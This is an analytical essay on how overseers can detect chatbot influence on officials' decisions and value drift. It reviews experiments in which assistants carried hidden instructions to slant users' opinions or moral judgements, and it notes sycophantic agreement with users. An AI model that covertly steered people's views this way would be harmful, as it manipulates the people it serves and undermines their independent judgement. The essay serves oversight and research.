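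If the form took three minutes to fill in, an official who used a chatbot ten times a day would lose half an hour a day. A department could reasonably require it only for decisions above a certain value or those that affect someone's legal rights, and exempt requests to tidy up an email. It would also have to decide who could see the forms, because officials who expected the press to publish their first thoughts would have a reason to make them bland.

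An official can easily game the form. Suppose the bus official starts at 40, consults a chatbot on her phone and gets the answer 60. She then enters 55 as her provisional view, asks the same question on her work account and enters 55 again. Her true weight of advice was 0.75, but the form would give 0, and its timestamps would look correct. She could also write something too vague to contradict, such as "minded to consider all options", so the form should require a choice between named options.

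Stating a view first may also change the decision. Tejeda and colleagues found little sign of this in people's accuracy. Across the three AIs, participants who saw the suggestions from the start were right 57%, 62% and 68% of the time, compared with 56%, 61% and 65% for those who answered first. But the two groups could still have relied on the AI to different degrees, accepting different suggestions and making different mistakes. The participants also had no reputation to protect, unlike a minister who has put her view in writing.

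An experiment on moral choices gives more cause for concern. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants made ten decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, then saw an assessment of themselves that supposedly came from an AI. Their choices before and after the assessment were nearly identical. The researchers suggested, but only after seeing the result, that people had settled on a rule during the first ten decisions and then resisted the AI's input. The task also made a rule unusually easy to form, because one of the two patients always had a life expectancy of 20 years and no dependants.

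A department could test the effect by requiring the form for a random half of some routine decisions, such as applications for small grants. If officials departed from the chatbot's recommendations more often when they had filled in the form, it had probably made them more independent, or more stubborn. In that case, a form filled in honestly would still measure how far an official moved on that decision, but it would be a less reliable guide to how much she relies on a chatbot when nobody asks for her view first.

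## Experiments with slanted assistants and the detection of framing

Asking people for their opinion before they use an AI assistant may make them cling to it, so some researchers leave that question out. They randomly assign people to assistants with different slants and compare the groups' opinions afterwards. In large groups, the average opinion beforehand will be about the same, so a sizeable difference afterwards probably comes from the assistants. These experiments can't show that a particular official changed her mind, but they suggest what an overseer should look for in her log.

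### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant, powered by OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group and bad when helping the other.

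People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The effect on the posts was about d = 0.5, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant thought social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19).

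The assistants therefore changed people's writing more than their views. If an overseer finds a chatbot's arguments in an official's memo, the official's views have probably moved less than the memo suggests.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the experiment to ask participants what they had believed before the task. The assistants had affected even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. An official who tries to recall her view from before a chat may misremember it in the same way.

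*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 of the same writing sessions to see which topics people wrote about. The favourable assistant often suggested text about global connections, and its users wrote more about them. Users of the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying. The researchers also found that people wrote more about a topic when they had seen suggestions on it, even after accounting for the text they accepted. This is weaker evidence of influence because the assistant continued what people had already typed, so a writer who brought up loneliness would probably have received suggestions about it.

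The researchers also interviewed 19 other people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions. Some had rejected a suggestion and then written a counter-argument to it, so the suggestion determined their topic even though they used none of its wording. Two others said they came to trust the assistant and began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. An overseer could use the same method by going through a log with the official and asking what she was thinking at each point. The log would need to include the suggestions she rejected as well as the ones she used.

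### Budgets and defence spending

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave people a task closer to an official's work. They asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Participants proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and made a final decision. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral.

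Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from those made by people who talked to the neutral chatbot. Party loyalty therefore did little to prevent the chatbots from influencing people, at least in a game where they had no voters to answer to.

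The researchers had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques and themes in each conversation, and checked 5% of its labels by hand. The three chatbots used similar techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but emphasised different themes. The conservative chatbot talked more about security than the neutral one did, and the liberal chatbot differed from the neutral one most on fairness and economics. The hidden instructions could also have changed which budget the chatbot recommended, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice of themes changed how the money was allocated.

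Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of framing in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. Their 336 participants rated their support for US defence spending from 1 to 8, before and after talking to a chatbot that favoured an increase, favoured a decrease or stayed neutral. According to the researchers, all three chatbots gave the same facts. Support rose by 0.18 points with the pro-increase chatbot and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. It fell by 0.44 with the pro-decrease chatbot, which was not significantly different from the fall with the neutral one.

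The researchers concluded that framing alone can shift preferences, but they told both slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user and told the neutral one to avoid persuasion. The chatbots therefore differed in how hard they tried to persuade as well as in framing, which weakens the claim. Another 178 people had dropped out or failed to finish. If people who disliked a chatbot's arguments were more likely to quit, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

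Wise and colleagues also reported that slanted chatbots sometimes pushed people in the opposite direction. They counted 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the pro-decrease chatbot as wanting more defence spending, but also 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. The possible evidence that the argument backfired is therefore a difference of only three people.

### Whether people noticed the slant

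Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant's suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Only 10% of those whose views it supported said no, compared with 30% of those whose views it opposed. Most participants did not think the assistant had changed their argument. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues denied any influence because he or she had rejected some of the suggestions. Rejecting suggestions is a poor test of influence, since the assistant had still chosen the ideas the writer was considering.

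People are better at detecting a chatbot's slant when it argues openly. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants could tell whether a chatbot had agreed or disagreed with them. They were worse at recognising disagreement than agreement, possibly because the chatbot was polite.

In Fisher's experiment, 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and they appeared to be influenced about as much as those who did not. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign who would notice the bias, so the people who did may have differed from the others in other ways. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from noticing.

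Researchers can, however, randomly choose whom to warn. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans, some of whom read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. The chatbot persuaded that group less. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a warning helped.

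A warning can also make people resist good advice. In the experiment with 2,144 people, ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus view among economists and had been instructed to be truthful. An official who says she knew about a chatbot's bias has not shown that she resisted it. Her knowledge is more persuasive evidence of resistance if a dated note shows that she knew about the bias before the chat and looked for the missing arguments.

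### Why random assignment works and one log does not

Nobody can observe what a participant who used a slanted assistant would have thought after using a neutral one. Random assignment gets around this for groups, because chance alone decides who uses which assistant. The groups should then be alike on average in their politics, experience and other sources of advice, including anything the researchers forgot to measure. The neutral group's average therefore shows roughly what the slanted group's average would have been without the slant:

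average effect = average outcome in slanted group − average outcome in neutral group

The average effect doesn't show which individuals were affected. In Jakesch's survey, 45% of people with the favourable assistant approved of social media, compared with 35% of unaided people. If the assistant turned nobody against social media, then about 35 of every 45 approvers would have approved anyway. The chance that it changed a given approver's answer is then 10 in 45, or 22%, and nothing in that person's post would show whether it did.

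Even a change of mind recorded in an official's log is hard to interpret, because the log has no comparison group. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) assigned 83 people to chatbots that disagreed with them, agreed with them or gave both sides. Opinions changed in 59% of conversations with the disagreeing chatbot, but also in 31% of those with the balanced one.

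An overseer can't subtract 31% as a standard rate, because the rate varies with the task. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's judgement, and could then change their own answer. They changed it 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

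The official's own messages also shape the conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that this is a problem even in an experiment. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll randomly assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll insults the chatbot and the conversation gets worse. Comparing everyone assigned to the rude chatbot with everyone assigned to a polite one still gives a fair estimate of the effect of the assignment, but comparing people who had rude conversations with people who had polite ones does not, because their personalities affected both the conversation and their later opinions.

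The same problem would arise if an overseer collected the logs of 50 officials and compared those who received one-sided answers with those who received balanced ones. Officials who already favoured one side would be more likely to ask for arguments for it, and more likely to choose it whatever the chatbot wrote.

### Coding an answer for emphasis and omission

A log does let an overseer examine the chatbot's answer. She can start with a list of the options and considerations that a competent adviser would have covered. Ideally, people who haven't seen the answer draw up this list from earlier reports, consultation responses and the law. If the overseer writes it after reading the answer, she will probably miss whatever the answer left out.

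Suppose a council official is deciding what to do with a closed swimming pool. She asks a chatbot, "We can't keep pouring money into the old swimming pool. Should we sell the site or repair the pool?" The chatbot recommends selling. The overseer compares this answer with a council report from the year before, which had considered four options.

| Option in the report | Position in the answer | Words | Advantages given | Drawbacks given |
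|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the site | First | 120 | 4 | 1 |
| Repair the pool | Second | 60 | 1 | 3 |
| Lease it to a swimming club | Missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build a smaller pool | Missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chatbot put selling first, gave it two-thirds of the words and listed four of the five advantages under it. It also left out two options. A good adviser might have mentioned the swimming club, but these omissions are weaker evidence of framing because the official asked only about selling and repairing.

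The overseer should also mark which considerations the answer stresses, as Fisher and colleagues did with security and fairness. An answer may mention both money and children's swimming lessons, but spend three paragraphs on money and half a sentence on the lessons. Two people should mark each answer separately, because emphasis is partly a matter of judgement. Jakesch's judges agreed 84% of the time when they labelled the same sentence for or against social media, which was an easier task than judging emphasis.

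An answer can be uneven without being biased. If the pool's roof is about to collapse, repair really does have more drawbacks. The table shows where the answer departs from the earlier report, and the overseer then has to decide whether each departure was justified.

### Replaying the prompt

The overseer can run a replay test to find out whether the official's wording slanted the answer. She writes a more neutral version, "Should the council sell the site of the swimming pool or repair the pool?", and sends each version to the same model 100 times, opening a new chat each time. Someone else then sorts the answers by what they recommend, without seeing which version produced them. Judge Newsom ran a small test of this kind when he collected 30 chatbot answers about physical restraint, although he varied the chatbot and kept the wording the same.

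Suppose the official's wording leads to a recommendation to sell in 80 of 100 runs, and the neutral wording in 50 of 100. The official's wording raised the chance of that recommendation by 30 percentage points. Some of the gap could be luck, since chatbots vary their answers. The usual margin of error for two such percentages is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.125

The real difference is therefore probably between about 17 and 43 points. With only ten runs of each version, a result of 8 against 5 could easily be chance, because the margin of error would be about 40 points. Most people try only a single rerun, which provides almost no evidence.

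The test also helps to interpret the one answer the official received. If her wording never turned a recommendation to sell into one to repair, then 50 of the 80 recommendations to sell would have appeared with the neutral wording too. The chance that her wording produced the recommendation in her log is therefore 30 in 80, or about 38%, so a neutral question would probably have led to the same advice.

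None of this shows how the answer affected the official. If a recommendation to sell made her 10 percentage points more likely to sell, her wording raised the chance of a sale by only 3 points on average (0.3 × 10). The 0.3 comes from the replay test, but the 10 has to come from evidence about her, such as a dated record of her first opinion. Her prompt is weak evidence of that opinion, because the line about pouring money into the pool may have come from her manager's email.

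### Separating the user's slant from the model's

A one-sided answer may come from the official's wording, the model's own tendencies or both. The overseer can try to tell these causes apart by sending both versions of the prompt to several models. In the swimming-pool example, she might get these results.

| Model | Recommends selling, official's wording | Recommends selling, neutral wording | Difference |
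|---|---|---|---|
| The official's chatbot | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 30 points |
| Another company's model | 78 of 100 | 46 of 100 | 32 points |
| A third company's model | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 5 points |

The official's wording shifted the answers of her chatbot and the second model by about the same amount, which suggests that the tilt came from her prompt and not from a quirk of her chatbot. The third model favours selling even when the question is neutral. If she had used that model, its existing tendency would explain most of the result, and her wording could have added at most ten points.

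A prompt that leans the other way is also worth trying, such as "We can't let the town lose its swimming pool. Should we sell the site or repair the pool?" If the official's chatbot now recommends selling in only 20 runs, it tends to agree with whoever is asking. Jakesch and colleagues ran into this tendency when they built their assistant. The model began to agree with participants who argued strongly against the opinion the researchers had chosen. To stop this, the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before each participant's latest sentence.

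Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are neutral. Three models may all recommend selling because they share a bias, since companies train their models on much of the same text, or because selling is the better choice.

### When a replay misleads

Even if the log records which model the official used, the overseer may not be able to run it, because companies withdraw old models and update others under the same name. Researchers, too, are sometimes unclear about which model they used. Wise and colleagues name GPT-4-turbo in one passage and GPT-4o in another, so a reader would not know which to use to repeat their conversations. A replay on a newer model can still show that the official's wording is leading, but it is weaker evidence about the answer she got.

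Hidden instructions can lead an overseer who replays a logged conversation to the wrong conclusion. In the experiments by Jakesch and Fisher, the slant came from text that participants never saw. If an overseer had replayed a participant's side of a saved conversation on an ordinary account, the new answers would probably have been more balanced, and the overseer might have dismissed the original answers as a fluke. Saved memories cause the same problem.

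The overseer can check for this by replaying the prompt unchanged and comparing the new answers with the logged one. Suppose the log contains a firm recommendation to sell, but only 3 of 100 replays produce one. The original may have been a rare answer. More probably, the model, its instructions or its memory was different, and the overseer should ask the provider or the employer what changed.

Settings also affect a model's answers, including the temperature, which Newsom's clerk turned down to zero. Jakesch and colleagues used a temperature of 0.85, and Wise and colleagues used 0.2. At zero, a model that would otherwise recommend selling in 55 of 100 runs might do so every time, and the overseer could mistake a near tie for a strong preference.

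Long conversations are harder to replay than single questions. If the overseer changes the official's first message, the chatbot's reply will change, and the official's second message may no longer make sense. Fresh and Shin distinguish the effect of a whole conversation from the effect of one message given everything before it. The effect of one message is more practical to test. The overseer keeps the conversation unchanged up to a certain point, changes one message and compares the chatbot's next answers.

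The hardest problem is that people may not agree on what a neutral answer is. The supposedly neutral swimming-pool prompt still puts selling first and leaves out the swimming club. Fisher and colleagues tested their neutral chatbot with a political questionnaire, and it declined to take a side on 76% of the questions. Yet both Democrats and Republicans became more favourable to unfamiliar policies that liberals tend to support after using the chatbot to learn about them. The chatbot may have had a hidden slant, or the policies may have sounded reasonable once explained.

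An overseer can reduce the problem by asking people on both sides of the dispute to write neutral prompts and reporting the results for every prompt. If five such prompts each lead the assistant to recommend selling in 45 to 55 of 100 runs, the official's 80 stands out. If the results range from 30 to 75, the overseer has much less reason to call the official's prompt leading.

### Whether the effects carry over to officials

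Jakesch, Fisher and Wise all recruited members of the public online and paid them for a short task. A chatbot would probably influence an experienced budget officer less. She knows more about city spending than most people who play the mayor in such a task, her colleagues will object if she takes 6 points from the police, and much of her budget is probably committed already.

The researchers also made their assistants unusually slanted. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what such a model could do, and 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported the intended side. An official who uses an ordinary chatbot will usually get less slanted answers, unless her own prompts steer the chatbot to one side.

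Other differences could make the effects larger. An official may consult a chatbot many times about the same decision, while participants had a single session. She may also be in a hurry. In Jakesch's experiment, the assistants affected the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds nearly twice as much as those of people who took four to six minutes. The researchers didn't randomly assign the writing times, though, so the quick writers may have cared less about the subject.

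Expertise may protect officials less than it seems to, since they often decide on matters they know little about. A councillor who understands housing may still need a chatbot to explain a rule on importing timber. Other advisers correct a chatbot's slant only if they are independent of it. If the civil servant who briefs a minister used the same chatbot with a similar prompt, the minister will hear the same emphasis twice and may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

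Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the conversation. According to Wise and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large experiment, found that some effects lasted for weeks. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) went beyond opinions and tested whether chatbots with a concealed aim could get people to sign real UK petitions. Its comparison group talked about unrelated subjects such as recycling, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of slant. A balanced conversation about the petition might also have produced signatures. Signing a petition is also much easier than making an official decision such as closing a swimming pool.

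The experiments show that a slanted assistant can sway people who disagree with it, often without their noticing, so it could plausibly influence an official too. But the effect on a real mayor could be close to zero or larger than in any of these studies, so the 5.7 points that Democrats cut from education are not a reliable estimate of it.

A department could get a better estimate by experimenting with its own staff. It could secretly give officials biased advice on old or invented cases and tell them afterwards, though doing this on real cases would be indefensible. For live cases, its chatbot could list the same options in a random order. Nobody would receive worse advice, because no order is more correct than another. If officials chose the first option noticeably more often than the others, the department would know that order affects its staff, although it still couldn't tell which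 decisions would have been different.

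## Large collections of conversations and the search for value drift

The experiments with slanted assistants mostly measured opinions within minutes of one conversation. A gradual change in an official's values would take months or years, and few experiments last that long. Chatbot companies hold millions of conversations, and researchers have begun to search large collections of them for signs that AI changes what people believe and value.

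*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. In one example, a chatbot pressures someone who cares about a forest into thinking that economic needs should override protecting it.

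### How the study rated conversations

AI models read the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out conversations with little bearing on these risks, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each one for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions. It also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely, such as treating the chatbot as an authority.

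Each rating was none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, the levels were roughly as follows.

| Rating | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The chatbot helps the user work out her own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for its opinion on values but decides for herself |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks it to judge right and wrong, for example whether she is a good person |
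| Severe | The user systematically hands her moral judgements over to it |

These ratings measure only the potential for distortion. Opus counted a distortion as actual only if the text contained a sign that it had happened, such as a user writing that she regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. It checked for such signs only in conversations with moderate or severe potential.

To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, making 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it seems, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". With only one human rater, the check also doesn't show how often two people would have agreed.

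The researchers tested the screening step on another 5,000 conversations. It discarded about 12% of those that the full ratings marked as having moderate or severe potential for distortion, so the study probably missed some cases.

### Why finding no distorted value judgements proves little

Even severe potential for distortion was rare, and the most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues detected actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and of actions in 0.018%, or about 270. They detected no actual distortion of value judgements.

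The researchers warn against reading this as proof that it did not occur. Their method could detect it only if the user showed signs of recognising the harm in the same conversation. Someone might regret a judgement and never tell Claude, or might not notice that her judgement had changed. They compare this to people who "lose themselves" in a relationship and realise only years later.

The classifier for distorted value judgements was also the least tested part of the study. The researchers had a handful of confirmed examples of distorted beliefs and actions to test against, but could find none of distorted value judgements. Yet in a separate set of data, they report an approval rate for conversations with actual distortion of value judgements, so the classifier apparently flagged some. The zero count may mean that such cases are very rare, or that the classifier misses most of them.

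The study could not have detected value drift, because Opus read each conversation separately. Suppose an official asks Claude about prison sentences a hundred times over two years, and gradually starts to assume in her questions that longer sentences are better. Opus could rate every one of those conversations "none", because someone would have to compare the early conversations with the late ones to see the change.

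The figures also describe consumers, whose conversations differ from an official's. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, where the rate of moderate or severe potential was below 1%. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and 5% for society and culture. A minister who uses a chatbot mainly to discuss policy might have a higher rate than the average consumer, but the study can't show how much higher.

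An official's satisfaction with a chatbot is not evidence that her judgement was unaffected. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user's beliefs had actually become distorted. The share was lower than average for conversations with actual distortion of value judgements or actions, partly because the classifier used regret as one sign of it. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

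### How much a flag on one official is worth

Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for the classifier, so a department could run something similar on its officials' chats. How the department should respond to a flagged chat depends heavily on how rare real distortion is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot distorts an official's judgement in 0.1% of conversations. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the others (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, the classifier would produce these results.

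| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement distorted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Judgement not distorted | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct. The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of the innocent conversations, but there are so many of them that this produces 999 false alarms.

The classifier for the Claude conversations must have raised fewer false alarms than this, because it flagged only 0.048% of all the conversations for actual distortion of beliefs, and even if every flag was wrong, the false alarm rate could be no higher. But the study doesn't establish what proportion of the flags were right, and the error rate might be much higher for officials. Ratings of potential are even easier to misread. Conversations rated as having potential to distort actions typically involved users who repeatedly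 asked what to say and accepted the answers, which is also a routine part of a speechwriter's job.

Several flags on the same official are not much stronger evidence than one. At the invented error rate, an official with 500 innocent conversations would get about five false flags. If her job makes her chats resemble the pattern the classifier detects, she would get many more, all for the same reason.

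The flags are more useful for deciding which conversations to read first. In the invented example, a reader could find 90 of the 100 real cases by reading the 1,089 flagged conversations instead of all 100,000. A flag is also more likely to be correct if there was already good reason to suspect a problem. If one conversation in ten involved distortion, the same classifier would flag 90 of 100 real cases and 9 of the 900 others, so about 91% of its flags would be correct. The overseer would need evidence other than the classifier's flags for that one-in-ten rate, such as dated notes showing that the official's view changed after a chat.

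### Model updates and the WildChat logs

Detecting drift requires conversations from different dates. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for changes over a year in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT's models. They suspected a feedback loop in which companies train models on what people write, the models repeat popular opinions, and people treat the repetition as independent confirmation. The next model learns from people who have become more confident in those opinions. Over time, a population could settle on a narrow set of beliefs, some of them false.

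Qiu and colleagues first built a mathematical model of this loop, with one AI and a number of people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes her own observations and also hears the AI's estimate, which already includes what she told it, so she counts her own opinion twice. The group settles on a false answer if:

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

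In this model, a trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it. With 100 people, both kinds of trust need only be slightly above 0.1. That is a low threshold, but the people in the model never talk to each other or ask where the AI got its estimate. The researchers acknowledge that fact-checking and other factors would move a real population away from this outcome.

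They then tested the idea on WildChat, which contained 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They removed about 98,000 of these because they looked automated. Language models listed the concepts in the conversations and picked out the ones related to morality, politics or religion. The researchers arranged all the concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips and broader groups nearer the trunk. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. For a single pair:

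diversity = 1 − log(concepts in the tree ÷ concepts in the branch) ÷ log(concepts in the tree)

In a tree of 10,000 concepts, two concepts score 0 if they are identical, 0.5 if they share a branch of 100 concepts, and 1 if they share only the trunk. The full measure averages the ratio inside the first logarithm over many pairs.

The test used the three dates when the WildChat site switched to an updated version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and there was enough data to compare. The researchers fitted one curve to the diversity scores before each switch and another to those after it, then checked whether the slope changed abruptly. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so an abrupt change at the switch suggests that the new version contributed to it.

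On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three dates, but for one of the GPT-3.5 updates the result depended on how the researchers measured diversity. Over the whole year, concepts related to values became less diverse among GPT-4 users and more diverse among GPT-3.5 users.

Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but the result was statistically significant for only two of them, and not for the main measure (p = 0.07).

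The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. With only three dates, the timing could be a coincidence. If a war or an election began near one of them, many users might have asked about the same subject regardless of the update. A new version might also have attracted different uses, although the researchers tried to rule out a short rush to try it.

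A more basic objection is that the measure counts subjects, not opinions. Two hundred people who ask about the same election will use similar concepts even if they vote for different parties. A fall in diversity across a population also doesn't show that any one person's values changed.

It is also not always clear which conversations come from the same person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which also used WildChat, treats each scrambled internet address as a user and warns that this is far less reliable than a login. People in an office might share one address, and someone who works at home and in a café might have two. A department can tell users apart more reliably because its logs can identify the account behind each chat.

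*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 300 people who had obtained their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it. Between December 2022 and January 2026, they used ChatGPT for an increasingly wide range of topics. This is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' findings, since individuals can broaden their interests while the group's ideas about morality and politics become more alike. It also shows that an official's prompts will probably change over three years for reasons unrelated to her values.

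### Studies that question the same people more than once

Researchers can avoid guessing people's values from their prompts by asking about them directly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise strangers on real dilemmas in three rounds. In the second round, most participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any values. The rest read a fixed AI-written text. After each round, everyone completed a standard questionnaire about the importance of various values.

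Immediately after the second round, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than people who had only read the text. The gap was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and came mainly from values such as personal success. By the third round, which had a new dilemma and no AI, the gap had almost disappeared. Participants' opinions of their chatbot did not predict how far they had shifted.

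Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting values, which usually change over years, from the priorities she applies in a particular judgement. Their chatbots changed these priorities, which is not value drift. But if an official consults a chatbot before every decision, a shift that fades within an hour could still affect each one.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found an effect that lasted longer. They asked 53 people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Participants then discussed half the scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency on acts they had rated above 5 and for a stricter view on acts they had rated below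 5. They discussed the other scenarios with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the average rating of the acts the chatbot had defended fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 right after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people with an act the chatbot had condemned, the average rating of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the other scenarios barely changed.

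Regression to the mean could explain part of this. People who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time, and people who give an unusually low one tend to give a higher one, even if nobody argues with them. The chatbot always pushed in the direction the ratings would have drifted anyway. Ratings for the comparison scenarios averaged near the middle of the scale, so rises and falls there could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

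The two studies are compatible. Teng's chatbot tried to change people's minds, and the researchers later asked about the same scenarios again. Rahman's chatbots did not argue for a side, and the later dilemmas were new. Participants in Hong Kong may have kept a new opinion about a manager and his relative without changing how much they valued fairness in general. Neither study followed anyone for longer than about two weeks, so neither can show what happens to an official who uses a chatbot for years.

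### Designing a test for one official

Suppose an official decides appeals against visa refusals, and an overseer suspects that two years of using a chatbot have made her harsher. Visa appeals suit a test of this because they are numerous and similar.

The overseer needs a baseline of decisions the official made before she first used AI, preferably covering at least a year. The first chat in the log doesn't reliably show when she started, since she may have used AI earlier on an account the overseer doesn't know about. The official and her colleagues may remember details that help to date her first use.

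The overseer also needs to ask the same kind of question repeatedly. Real appeals vary, so every six months the official could decide 20 invented ones without AI. She should do this at least a day after last using the chatbot, so that any temporary shift, like the one Rahman and colleagues found, can wear off. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) gave participants the same 20 dilemmas on three occasions over three weeks. Repeating the cases makes the answers easy to compare, but an official might remember what she decided last time. New cases of matching difficulty avoid that, provided other people have checked that the difficulty matches.

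Someone could instead ask an AI to infer the official's values from her chats. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a chatbot did this for users after a few weeks of casual conversation. The researchers studied how people felt about the inferences but did not set out to test whether they were accurate.

The dates of model changes can also help. Qiu and colleagues used the dates when the WildChat site switched versions, which were usually later than OpenAI's release dates. The overseer should likewise find out when the official's own account switched. If her refusals rose soon after a switch, and those of colleagues using another company's chatbot did not, the new version becomes a more plausible cause. A gradual drift might not produce such a jump.

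Finally, the overseer should compare the official with colleagues who handle similar appeals without a chatbot. Suppose she refused 20% of appeals before she used AI and 32% afterwards, while her colleagues went from 20% to 28%. Something other than her chatbot probably raised everyone's refusals by about 8 points, which leaves 4 points particular to her:

(32 − 20) − (28 − 20) = 4

The 4-point difference between her change and the group's average may be luck. If she decided 200 appeals in each period, the margin of error on her 12-point rise alone is about 8.5 points. The variation among her colleagues is another guide. If 5 of 20 colleagues also moved at least 4 points away from the average change, hers is unremarkable. If she moved further from it than all 20, the chance of that by luck would be about 1 in 21, assuming she was otherwise like them.

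That calculation works only if the overseer chose her for a reason other than the rise in her refusals, such as her heavy use of AI. If the overseer chose her because her refusals had risen so much, the 1 in 21 is meaningless, since someone in any group of 21 has to have the largest rise.

The timing of the change can help separate drift from a temporary shift that recurs at each decision. Drift should build up over months and persist when she works without AI, while a temporary shift should appear soon after she starts using the chatbot, stay about the same size, and vanish when she stops. The department could test this by switching off her chatbot for randomly chosen weeks. If she has become harsher on real appeals but not on the invented ones, which she decides without AI, her lasting values have probably not changed.

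### When the topics change but the values do not

If the overseer only counts how often the official's prompts favour a harsh outcome, a change in the official's workload can look like a change in her values. Suppose she favours refusal in 50% of prompts about cases with a security concern and in 10% of the others. In the first year, a quarter of her prompts concern security. In the second, her manager gives her more of these cases and the share rises to three-quarters. The overall share of her prompts favouring refusal rises from 20% to 40%, even though her rate for each type of case stays the same.

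| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts about security | 25% | 75% |
| Favours refusal in security prompts | 50% | 50% |
| Favours refusal in other prompts | 10% | 10% |
| Favours refusal overall | 20% | 40% |

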